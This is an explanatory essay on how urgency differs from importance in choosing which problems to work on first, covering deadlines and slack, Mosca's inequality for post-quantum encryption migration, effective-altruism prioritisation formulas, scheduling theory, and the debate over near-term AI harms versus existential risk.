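# Urgency in deciding which problems to solve first

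## What makes a problem urgent rather than important?

A problem's importance is how much better the world would be if somebody solved it, whenever that happens. Its urgency is how much the world loses if work on it starts later instead of now. Governments, companies, charities and researchers need both measures to set priorities because they can't work on every problem at once. People often rank problems by importance, tractability (how much of a problem a given amount of extra work would solve) and neglectedness (how little others work on it), but somebody still has to decide what to do this year and what to leave until next year. That decision is especially hard for risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where the stakes may be very large, nobody knows how soon the danger will arrive, and some of the work may take many years.

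A task can be more urgent than another that matters more and is due sooner. For example, a cook has promised bread in an hour and coffee in fifteen minutes. Heating the oven and baking the bread will take the full hour, and making the coffee will take ten minutes. The guests may care more about the coffee, but it can wait five minutes, while the oven has to go on now. Both will be ready on time if the cook turns on the oven first, but the bread will be ten minutes late if the cook makes the coffee first.

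Urgency depends on slack, which is the time left before a deadline minus the time the work needs. Project managers also call this float. The bread has 60 − 60 = 0 minutes of slack and the coffee has 15 − 10 = 5. Work with zero slack must start now. If slack is negative, the work is already late, and the cook has to move the deadline, work faster or serve something else. The latest starting time is the deadline minus the time needed, so if it is now noon, the oven must go on at 12:00 and the coffee at 12:05. At 12:05 the coffee becomes urgent too, although it is no more important than it was at noon.

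Lead time is the time between starting work and its taking effect, and it is usually longer than the hours of labour involved. Officials may draft a factory safety rule in three months, but if the legislature takes a year to pass it and factories then get two years to comply, the lead time is over three years. Anyone who calculates the slack from the drafting time alone will start far too late.

Urgency here means how much would be lost by putting a problem off, so it depends on the stakes as well as the deadline, whereas in everyday speech almost anything with a near deadline is urgent. If solving one problem is worth 100 units and it can wait ten years, while solving another is worth 10 units and it can't wait at all, it makes sense to start with the smaller problem, although the other is ten times as important. Putting off the larger problem for a year loses nothing, provided it really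 can wait ten years, but putting off the smaller one loses up to 10 units. If the smaller problem were worth only 0.1 units, missing the same deadline would hardly matter.

### Where urgency comes from

The simplest source of urgency is harm that will come soon. If forecasters expect a river to flood tonight, people have to lay sandbags this afternoon. But a problem can also be urgent long before it does any harm, because the chance to act may end early. Damp may take ten years to reach the rooms of a new house, but the builder can add a damp-proof layer cheaply only before the walls go up. A window of opportunity is a period in which people can still influence a problem, and it may close before the harm arrives.

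Near harms and closing windows make a problem urgent by cutting the time left, and long work does so by raising the time needed. A city that will need a new water tunnel in fifteen years, and will take fifteen years to dig it, has no time to spare, even though its water supply still works. A problem may also be urgent because other problems can't be solved until it is, so its deadline depends on theirs. If the walls of a house must be up by the end of September and take two months to build, the foundations must be finished by the end of July.

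A problem's urgency depends partly on how strictly other problems must wait for it. A prerequisite is a problem that must be solved before another can be solved at all, just as builders must lay foundations before they can put up walls. An enabling problem is one whose solution makes others easier or more likely to be solved, without being strictly required. For example, with a paved road to the building site, lorries can bring the bricks in a week. Without it, the builders have to carry them across a field for a month, and the house goes up three weeks late. The road is therefore worth building first only if it saves more than it costs.

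The harm from delay can also vary over time. With a hard deadline, delay does no harm until the slack runs out, and then the whole opportunity is lost. Someone catching a ten o'clock train can reach the platform at 9:30 or 9:58 and still travel, but by 10:01 the train has left. With other problems, delay does harm at a steady rate from the start. A tap that leaks 20 litres a day wastes another 140 litres for every week the repair is put off. Similarly, if a disease kills 1,000 people a year until someone finds a cure, and starting work on the cure a year later means finishing a year later, the delay leads to 1,000 more deaths.

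When a problem does steady harm, its urgency follows its importance fairly closely, because the worse the problem is, the more harm each year of waiting does. When a problem has a hard deadline, its urgency no longer follows its importance so closely. Many real problems combine steady harm with a deadline, and one of them has a well-known formula.

### A worked case: replacing encryption

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key and lets anyone check who signed a message. It works because certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. A large quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of matter, would solve some of them. Cryptographers have therefore developed post-quantum methods that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and the US standards institute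 NIST has issued standards for them. The remaining job is to put these methods into an enormous number of existing systems.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca set out the timing problem early. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that the switch has to happen before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and sooner still for systems that must keep secrets for a long time. An eavesdropper can record scrambled messages today, store them, and read them once the machine exists. The arithmetic now goes by the name of Mosca's inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that replacing the old method takes, and z the number of years until the old method fails. There is a problem if

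x + y > z.

If replacement starts now, the last message sent under the old method goes out in year y, just before the switch is complete, and it has to stay secret until year x + y. If the old method fails before then, the eavesdropper reads the message while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption method takes 5 years, and the old method will fail in 12. Since 10 + 5 is 15, which exceeds 12 by 3, the work should have started 3 years ago. Data sent after year 2 will still need protection in year 12, so the switch must be finished by year 2, ten years before the old method fails. That leaves 2 years for 5 years of work, so the slack is −3 years, which matches the first calculation.

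Being late does not make the work pointless. An organisation that starts today finishes in year 5, and the messages it sends between year 2 and year 5 become readable too soon. If it starts a year from now, it finishes in year 6 and exposes four years of messages instead of three. Past the deadline, then, the cost of delay is steady, at one more year of messages for each year of waiting. (This assumes that the whole switch takes effect at the end. An organisation that moves its most sensitive systems first loses less.)

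The result is very sensitive to x. Data that must stay secret for only one year give 1 + 5 = 6, which leaves six years of slack. For most digital signatures x is close to zero, because nobody can use a forgery before the means of forging exist. Federal deadlines in the United States fit this pattern. In Executive Order 14412, which the Federal Register (2026) printed in June, President Trump directed agencies to move the step in which computers agree on a key by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031, for their most valuable and sensitive systems. Mosca's sum would justify the extra year for signatures, though the order doesn't explain it.

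Nobody knows z, and the official dates have moved as guesses about it changed. The June order brought the work forward by four to five years from the earlier government-wide target of 2035, which The Hacker News (2026) traces to a 2022 memorandum. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Google had set itself a date of 2029.

### The announcements of December 2026

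On December 5, 2026, z came into question again, this time without any new quantum computer. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are nevertheless bringing their own switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Critical systems will finish earlier, but the companies did not say exactly when, and they named no algorithm.

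Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies had described the discoveries in much the same way. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but said industry and government should upgrade quickly. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

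Mosca's inequality implies that people may need to hurry even when there is no immediate threat. Suppose that in the example above z falls from 12 years to 9. Nobody can read anything for nine years, but the work is now six years late instead of three. Secrets that must be kept for ten years are in a worse position, because 10 alone is more than 9. The copies an eavesdropper has already made this year will become readable too soon however fast the replacement goes, and working faster can only limit how many more are made. Since the flaws were there all along, replacing the old methods was worth about as much in November as in December, but the companies learned that they might have less time to do it.

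The companies are working on two of the three numbers. Switching earlier lowers y. They may also prevent z from falling further by keeping their methods secret, restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards so that their models do not help others build attacks. It is doubtful how much time these measures will gain. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

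Outsiders cannot quantify the new z, and people with official information differed on how urgently to act. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods behind most web traffic and online banking, could be at risk (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). According to Otto, Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Horne's distinction is easy to defend on Mosca's terms, since a hospital's records have a much larger x than a shop's delivery notices.

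Hurrying also carries a risk. Otto reported that in the same week Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research offers no practical way to break them, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. An organisation that rushes to the new methods may therefore have to switch again. This is a reason to work on crypto-agility, the ability to swap one encryption method for another without disrupting everything else. Crypto-agility is an enabling problem, because an organisation can replace its encryption without solving it, but more slowly. Solving it lowers y for this switch and the next one. Finding out where an organisation uses encryption is closer to a prerequisite, since nobody can replace a method in a system they do not know they have, so the NSA's advice to network operators included making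 an inventory.

The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. Buyers of such equipment need to act before they order it, even if it then works for years without trouble. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

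### Terms for the AI case

With encryption, people can write down x, y and z and argue about the values. Debates about AI use the same ideas, but with far less agreement on the numbers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Such a risk is important because the loss would be so large, and its deadline is hard because no later effort could reverse the loss. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend. If a badly aligned system could become powerful enough that nobody could undo its mistakes, alignment has to work before that system exists.

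Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Superintelligence is more capable still, far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Not everyone uses the terms this way. In their December statement, the NSA and its partners applied "Super Intelligence" to the frontier models that companies have already built. The distinction between transformative AI and superintelligence matters for deadlines because transformative AI might arrive well before superintelligence, and a safety measure that is good enough for one may fail with the other.

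The length of the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence depends partly on whether there is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. If the gap is one year, and a measure that must be ready for superintelligence takes three years to prepare, work on it would have to start at least two years before transformative AI arrives.

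## Should urgency count as a separate criterion?

The ranking by importance, tractability and neglectedness leaves dates out altogether. It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The philosopher William MacAskill defined the three terms strictly enough for people to multiply them:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar.

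The fractions stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar would do.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, and that a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it. If people already spend $10 million a year on the problem, an extra $100,000 is a 1% increase and does 1 unit of good. If they already spend $100 million, the same $100,000 is a 0.1% increase and does a tenth as much good. Neglectedness matters here only because returns diminish. People do the easiest work first, so each later dollar achieves less.

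The formula doesn't include when the harm will happen or how long people have to prevent it. Contributors to effective altruist forums have repeatedly pointed this out. One asked whether, if two events could each wipe out humanity, the one likely to come sooner should get more resources. Another gave the example of a student with a quiz on Monday, worth 10% of the grade, and a test on Friday on different material, worth 20%. It makes sense to spend Sunday on the quiz, because work after Monday can't improve the quiz mark, and Sunday's work would add little to the test mark when the student still has most of the week to revise for it.

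### Counting the work still to come

Michael St. Jules has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that neglectedness can already cover urgency. He proposes counting the resources that other people will put into a problem later as well as those they spend on it today. If a problem isn't urgent, others will probably get to it, so it is less neglected than it looks. If it is urgent, perhaps only a few people will work on it in time.

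Two hypothetical risks would do equal damage, but one is due in 10 years and the other in 50. Each gets 100 worker-years of effort a year, and a 1% increase in work on either does 1 unit of good. Someone has 10 more worker-years to give. Compared with this year's effort alone, that is a 10% increase for either risk, so they tie regardless of their dates. Compared with all the work people will do before the deadline, it is a 1% increase for the early risk (10 on top of 1,000 worker-years) and a 0.2% increase for the late one (10 on top of 5,000), so it does five times as much good on the early risk.

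It is easy to count the deadline twice here. Someone might multiply the early risk's score by five because it is due five times sooner, even though the calculation already accounts for the deadline. The early risk would then win by 25 to 1.

In *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends giving priority to risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp", advice that people often read as an extra criterion. People can put off dealing with later risks, but not with those about to strike. Later risks will also probably get more resources, because humanity will be more powerful and more people will have noticed the danger. It is also easier to see what to do about a danger that is close, and early work on a distant one is more likely to go astray. Sudden risks deserve priority because a slow one, such as climate change, gives the public and governments more chance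 to react. A sharp risk is one that is unlikely to be preceded by a smaller disaster that alerts people.

Ord's reasons mostly concern neglectedness and tractability, as he says himself about later risks. These reasons help in estimating the factors in the formula, and someone who has already taken future work into account in those estimates shouldn't give a problem extra points for being soon. The table applies the same 10 worker-years to several versions of the two risks.

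| Risk | Work that can still help (worker-years) | Good done by 10 more (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Due in 10 years, 100 a year throughout | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Due in 50 years, 100 a year throughout | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| Due in 50 years, 100 a year for ten years, then 400 | 17,000 | 0.06 |
| Due in 10 years, a warning after 5 raises work to 1,000 a year | 5,500 | 0.18 |
| Due in 50 years, a warning after 30 raises work to 1,000 a year | 23,000 | 0.04 |
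| Due in 50 years, but only work in the first 5 has any effect | 500 | 2.00 |

With these numbers, a risk due in 10 years with warning ranks slightly below one due in 50 years without warning, so sharpness can matter more than nearness. In the last row, if the chance to influence the late risk closes after five years, that risk is twice as urgent as the early one, which is a problem for any rule that simply favours early risks. St. Jules's proposal gives the right answer here only if one leaves out the 4,500 worker-years that will come too late to help. Campaigners against octopus farming are in a similar position, because it is probably easier to stop an industry that hardly exists than one with ten years of investment behind it.

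People disagree about whether near deadlines favour extra work in the case of AI. A reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that they do, partly because an early arrival is easier to plan for, since less of the world will have changed by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It separates the probability that advanced AI arrives by a certain date from how much good work would do if it did, to avoid counting a belief in early arrival twice.

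### Comparing what would happen otherwise

A more general answer is to compare what would happen with and without the extra work. Suppose a research project would do 5 units of good against either risk. If nobody does it now, there is a 10% chance that someone else will do it in time for the early risk and an 80% chance for the late one. The expected gain from doing it now is 4.5 units for the early risk and 1 unit for the late one. This comparison already includes other people's later work, so marking the late risk down again for being less neglected would count that work twice.

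The comparison also accounts for whether a problem is shrinking or growing by itself, which a count of the people working on it would miss. The share of people living in poverty has fallen over the past two centuries, while the number of farmed animals has risen as more people eat meat and dairy. Two problems of equal size today may therefore differ greatly in size in 50 years, even if nobody works on either.

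Predicting what others will do is difficult because they are making predictions too. If ten foundations each think it 90% likely that another will fund a project, all ten may leave it to the others, and the project never happens. A foundation that relies on others to act later should at least ask them whether they intend to.

The formula's three fractions multiply out to good done per dollar. Each can vary with time, so that their product is the good a dollar does in a particular year, and the units still cancel. Some people would like a separate term for urgency, but a fourth term measured in years would leave the answer in the wrong units unless someone redefined one of the others to cancel it.

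This way of writing it shows where urgency belongs. Suppose problems A and B each need one year's budget, and there will be a budget this year and another next year. Write A₁ for the good done by funding A this year and A₂ for the good done by funding it next year, and likewise for B. Funding A first gives A₁ + B₂, and funding B first gives B₁ + A₂. A should go first if

A₁ + B₂ > B₁ + A₂, which is the same as A₁ − A₂ > B₁ − B₂.

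Each side of the last inequality is the loss from putting a problem off for a year, which is its urgency. If A is worth 1 unit this year and nothing afterwards, while B is worth 2 units in either year, delaying A loses 1 unit and delaying B loses nothing. Funding A first gives 3 units in total and funding B first gives 2. So urgency is a difference between two values of the product, and multiplying it in as a fourth factor would be a mistake. Urgency also determines only the order in which to fund problems. If there will never be a second budget, the choice is between A₁ and B₁, and the money should go to B, however urgent A is.

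### A huge problem that can wait

A case discussed on the forums compares a huge problem with no deadline to a smaller one that people must solve this century. Suppose the huge problem is worth 1,000 units, the smaller one is worth 100, and solving the smaller one would take everybody's effort for 20 years. As with the earlier pair worth 100 and 10 units, the smaller problem should go first, provided the huge one can wait.

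One contributor suggested that animal welfare can wait because people could still work on it in 500 years. Another objected that anyone who wants to feel the urgency of ending animal farming need only watch a running count of the animals killed. In the invented case, if the huge problem does 5 units of harm a year, a 20-year delay adds 100 units of harm, which equals everything the smaller problem was worth. If the huge problem does more than 5 units a year, it should go first.

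Waiting can also make it less likely that anyone ever solves the huge problem. Later generations may lose interest, or an industry may grow up that profits from leaving things as they are. If 20 years of delay lower the chance of an eventual solution by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is again 100 units. If the smaller problem threatens human survival, 100 units is far too low a value for it, because nobody would be left to solve the huge one.

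### The pull of a short deadline

If urgency means how much would be lost by delay, an urgent task must be important, because little is lost by delaying an unimportant one. This contradicts a remark often credited to President Dwight Eisenhower, that "the urgent are not important, and the important are never urgent." But Eisenhower may have been right about how people behave. In some experiments, people were drawn to a task with a short deadline even when the deadline gave them no reason to choose it.

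There are often good reasons to do urgent tasks first. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) lists several: the important task may be harder, the reward for the urgent one may be sooner and more certain, or people may intend to do the important one afterwards. The researchers designed experiments to remove these reasons. In one, described by the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, they offered 124 people a choice between two tasks, both writing product reviews. The reward was three Hershey's Kisses for one task and five for the other. Almost everyone in one group chose five. The researchers told another group that one task had to be finished within 10 minutes and the other within 24 hours. The participants thought a computer had assigned the rewards at random, but the task with the shorter time limit always came with three chocolates. In this group, 31% chose three.

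Why We Buy, a marketing newsletter, reports the share in the group without deadlines as 13.3%. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is roughly eleven people, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 32 percentage points. The deadline probably made a difference, but this experiment alone doesn't show whether it was a large one. The researchers found similar results when they paid in money, and in surveys people who felt especially busy were more likely to choose the urgent task.

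Participants could choose only one task, like someone who will never have a second budget, so the payoff should have decided their choice. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the researchers ran five experiments and that the effect shrank when they reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice. It also described a second paper by the same Johns Hopkins researcher, in which a distant deadline made people think a task was harder, so they were more likely to put it off or give up. People may therefore neglect a problem due in 50 years both because nearer deadlines distract them and because the distant deadline makes the problem seem harder.

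FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research* listing, the largest obvious place to look, records no attempt to replicate the mere urgency effect. The listing is part of an atlas of attempts to repeat published findings and covers 38 studies from the journal, which published the original urgency experiments. Of those studies, 24 failed to replicate, 7 replicated and 7 had mixed results. The failure rate for the whole journal is probably lower, because researchers tend to repeat findings they already doubt. Even so, it would be unwise to put much weight on a finding from this journal that nobody seems to have repeated.

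An experiment with chocolates is also very different from the work of a foundation's grants committee, whose members have months to decide and colleagues to argue with. Still, a committee that lists deadlines can easily guard against the error by writing the expected good beside each one, as the researchers did when they reminded people of the payoffs. Listing urgency scores alone seems more likely to encourage the error than to correct it.

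### Present harms and future catastrophes

Since 2023, people who work on AI have argued about whether attention is going to the wrong deadlines. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Critics answered that such talk draws attention from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and surveillance. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts money and lawmakers' time from real ones.

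The critics have a reasonable case on timing. Present harms hurt people every month, and a fairer system next year does not undo an unfair loan refusal today. Attention is also limited. But attention to extinction could come from subjects other than AI, and alarm about one danger may make people more alert to the rest. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this second view, and argues that although distraction sometimes happens, people should generally assume that claims of it are false.

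In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems stayed high. Participants worried more about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

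With a sample that size, the result is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and laws. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about everything, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two grants, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Public concern about bias could stay the same while money and legislators' time moved elsewhere. Reading a few headlines may also affect people differently from a year of news coverage. An experiment in which people divided a fixed sum between reducing the two kinds of harm would test the critics' complaint more directly, though they would still be dividing money that wasn't theirs.

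The evidence from funding and policy in 2023 is mixed, but mostly unfavourable to the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But three of the four roundtables about risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in AI of every kind was rising that year, and the grants might otherwise have grown even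 faster.

Some people who want governments to act on AI think that talk of extinction isn't a good way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that the public responds more to nearby harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. This may help campaigners, but how well a message persuades people is little guide to which problem most needs work this year. A public worried about jobs may also demand laws that do nothing about catastrophes.

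The two camps' underlying disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will see any time spent on it as time taken from people who are suffering now. A survey, whatever its results, won't do much to sway someone who puts the chance at 10% within a decade. If the camps agreed about the risk, they would probably disagree little about whether working on it is a distraction.

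### Who gains from short forecasts?

Who benefits from naming an early arrival date matters because the date affects the score so much. In the table above, the risk due in 10 years scored 1 unit. If it were actually due in 30 years, with the same 100 worker-years of effort a year, it would score a third of a unit. A forecaster who makes a danger look three times closer than it is also makes work on it look three times as valuable.

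The writer Ben Hoffman raised this suspicion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Another member had called the date "the decision-relevant question", since it affects whether people should save for retirement or have children. Hoffman replied that this helped him understand why outsiders see an apocalypse cult. He found it even stranger that people who took the danger seriously would care more about the date than about what happens as machines take over mental work and how to make that go well. He argued that persuading followers that time is short is a general way for leaders to get them to defer, as governments do with emergency powers. Likewise, a charity that expects disaster in five years has a much better reason to ask for a donation today than one that expects it in fifty.

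The other member withdrew the word "the" as much too strong, but resented the suggestion of seeking authority. That member said the questions about retirement savings were meant to find out whether people acted on what they claimed to believe. A third participant interpreted the charge more mildly, saying that some people who talk about short timelines may have such motives without knowing it, and that others pick up the habit from them.

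In a wider argument on the same forum in 2019, several people pointed out that there are incentives to predict both short and long timelines. Universities and think tanks gain when a new technology looks dangerous, because people then want their advice. But many AI researchers remembered earlier periods when excitement and funding collapsed, so they had reason to prefer cautious forecasts, which also sounded more scientific. One critic of the charge of bias towards short timelines said somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long ones. If so, we can't tell from motives alone which way the forecasts are wrong, or by how much.

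A donor who hears a forecast from someone who raises money on it, or who sells AI, has reason to get a second opinion from someone who does neither. Policymakers have the same problem when the head of an AI company tells them that machines as capable as people are nearly here. They can use arguments from across the field to decide how to divide their effort between near and distant risks, and might still conclude that the company is right. One of the sceptics from 2019 admitted six years later to having been far too pessimistic about what AI would do in practice. The enthusiasts, "whatever their incentives", had been right that people were underrating it.

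## When one problem depends on another, which comes first?

The rule for funding A before B compared the loss from delaying each by a year, assuming that each took one year's budget. But most problems differ in length, and working on a long one delays everything after it. Scheduling theory, the mathematics of putting jobs in order, covers this case. Its simplest version has one team, a list of jobs, and a steady loss for every year that a job stays unfinished.

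Suppose problem A does 100 units of harm a year until a team solves it, which takes four years. Problem B does 30 units a year and takes one year. If the team starts with A, it finishes A after four years and B after five, so the total harm is 4 × 100 + 5 × 30 = 550. If it starts with B, the total is 1 × 30 + 5 × 100 = 530. The team should therefore start with B, even though A does more than three times as much harm each year.

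W. E. Smith published the general rule in 1956. Divide each job's yearly cost of delay by the number of years it takes, and start with the highest ratio. A scores 100 ÷ 4 = 25 and B scores 30 ÷ 1 = 30. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, the surviving chapters of a textbook that its authors started in 1977 and never finished, give a short proof. Take two neighbouring jobs in any plan, such as A followed by B, and swap them. B now finishes four years sooner, which saves 4 × 30 = 120, and A finishes one year later, which costs 100. No other job moves, so the swap gains 20. In general, if job i costs wᵢ a year and takes pᵢ years, moving job j ahead of it pays whenever

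wⱼpᵢ > wᵢpⱼ, which is the same as wⱼ/pⱼ > wᵢ/pᵢ.

Any plan that isn't in order of these ratios contains a neighbouring pair worth swapping, so it can't be the best plan.

If all the jobs take equally long, the rule puts the job with the highest cost of delay first, as before. Otherwise, misjudging how long a job takes matters as much as misjudging how bad the problem is. If A took three years instead of four, it would score 33 and go ahead of B.

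The rule also assumes that a half-finished job does no good. If the first year of work on A would remove half its harm, it makes sense to treat that year as a separate job. It scores 50 ÷ 1 = 50 and goes first. B comes next, followed by the rest of A, which scores 50 ÷ 3, or about 17. So even if a huge problem will take decades to solve, there may be good reason to start on the part that would do good early.

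### Adding a prerequisite

The team also has two more problems, C and D. C causes a loss of 5 units a year and takes one year to solve, but the team can't start A until it has solved C. D causes a loss of 10 units a year, takes one year to solve and is independent of the others. On its own ratio of 5, C would come last. But C and A together cause a loss of 105 units a year and take five years to solve, so their ratio is 105 ÷ 5 = 21. That puts the pair after B (30) and before D (10).

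| Order | Years in which the jobs finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 30 + 10 + 600 + 70 = 710 |
| C, B, A, D | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 5 + 60 + 600 + 70 = 735 |
| C, A, B, D | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 5 + 500 + 180 + 70 = 755 |
| B, D, C, A | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 30 + 20 + 15 + 700 = 765 |
| B, C, D, A | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 30 + 10 + 30 + 700 = 770 |

Doing D before C because C looks minor loses 55 more units than the best order. But B still comes first, even though C is a prerequisite.

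The last row shows why C and A belong together. D's ratio of 10 is higher than C's and lower than A's, so moving D ahead of C helps, and moving it behind A helps more. Any job scheduled between C and A has a ratio above 5, below 25, or both, so the team can always move it ahead of C or behind A without loss.

J. B. Sidney extended this to any set of prerequisites in 1975. Among all groups of jobs that include their own prerequisites, the group with the highest combined ratio goes first. The same rule then applies to the remaining jobs. In the example this gives B, then C and A, then D. Sidney's result doesn't settle the order inside a large group, which can be very hard to work out. In 1978 Eugene Lawler found a fast method for dependencies with a fairly simple structure, but he also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best order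 for every long list. But Lenstra and Shmoys show that any order that follows Sidney's groups, and respects the prerequisites inside them, costs at most twice the minimum.

A prerequisite is more urgent if several problems depend on it. Suppose P takes two years to solve and solving it does no good by itself, but the team must solve it before X, which takes one year and does 30 units of harm a year until it is solved. Dividing yearly harm by years of work gives P and X together a score of 30 ÷ 3 = 10, so an unrelated one-year problem that does 12 units of harm a year should go first. If P is also a prerequisite for Y, which takes one year and does 20 units of harm a year, the three together score 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5, and the unrelated problem should come after them.

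Both results assume that the team can start any job today unless another job blocks it. Sidney's grouping fails when some jobs become possible only later, according to *A (2 + ε)-approximation for precedence constrained single machine scheduling* (2017). Suppose a team can start a four-year job now and a one-year job in six months. Counting from today, it loses 10 for each year the long job is unfinished and 100 for each year the short job is unfinished. If it starts the long job and can't interrupt it, the total loss is 540. If it waits six months, does the short job and then does the long one, the total is 205. Interrupting the long job to do the short one would bring the total to 200, if the team lost nothing by stopping and restarting. People who expect something more urgent to turn up soon therefore have a reason to choose work they can interrupt.

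### Several teams and the critical path

When there are enough people to work on several jobs at once, a job has to wait only for the jobs it depends on. Kelley and Walker's *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) covers large engineering projects, in which managers have to coordinate designers, suppliers, builders and many others. Their critical path method finds the longest chain of dependent tasks. The project can't finish before that chain does, so the tasks on it have no slack if the project is to finish as early as possible.

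Suppose a hospital is adding a ward with a scanner. Design takes three months. Once the design is done, construction takes eight months, and the scanner takes five months to arrive. Installing the scanner takes one month and can start when both it and the building are ready. Recruiting staff takes four months and can start immediately, and training them on the installed scanner takes two months.

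Working forwards gives the earliest dates. Construction ends in month 11, installation in month 12 and training in month 14. Working backwards from month 14 gives the latest dates that would not delay the opening. The hospital could order the scanner in month 3 and must order it by month 6, so the order has three months of slack. Recruitment could start now and must start by month 8, so it has eight months. Design, construction, installation and training have no slack. If the ward doesn't have to open until month 16, every task has two more months of slack.

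Hiring staff faster wouldn't open the ward any sooner. Finishing construction four months faster would open it only three months sooner, because the builders would then be waiting for the scanner. Extra workers may not shorten the longest chain at all, as with research whose steps must be done in order.

The method finds the tasks that would delay this project, but gives no reason to prefer the project to another.

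### When the deadlines are hard

Smith's ratio no longer gives the right order when jobs have hard deadlines. If one team can meet every deadline, it can do so by always taking the job with the earliest deadline, regardless of what the jobs are worth. When some jobs are prerequisites for others, the team first has to set each prerequisite's deadline early enough to leave time for the jobs that depend on it. If A is due at the end of year 6 and takes four years, the team must finish its prerequisite, C, by the end of year 2.

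Suppose D is due at the end of year 3 and B at the end of year 7. B, which came first when delay did steady harm, can now go last. The order is C, D, A, B, and the jobs finish in years 1, 2, 6 and 7, all on time. Smith's order of B, C, A, D would finish D four years late.

If A's deadline were the end of year 4, the team couldn't meet it, because C and A together take five years. C would then stop being urgent, since its deadline came only from A. Before rushing to finish a prerequisite, it is worth checking that there will still be time for the work that depends on it.

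When there isn't time for everything, a job that will be late anyway may as well wait indefinitely, so the decision is which jobs to give up. Lenstra and Shmoys tell a story about two of the textbook's authors circling an airport in fog, among so many aircraft that some seemed likely to run out of fuel before they could land. There is a fast method for minimising the number of crashes, but minimising the number of deaths is NP-hard. The two thought that controllers who were short of time might solve the easier problem. This comforted them because they were in a very small plane, and minimising crashes counts every plane equally, to the disadvantage of passengers in large ones. Someone who tries to miss as few deadlines as possible makes the same mistake, because some deadlines matter far more than others.

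### What an enabling problem is worth

To value an enabling problem, add its own value to the help it gives. For each later problem, that help is the problem's value times the rise in the chance that someone solves it. If the enabling problem is worth v₀ by itself, and solving it raises the chance of solving problem i, worth vᵢ, by Δpᵢ, the total is

v₀ + v₁Δp₁ + v₂Δp₂ + …

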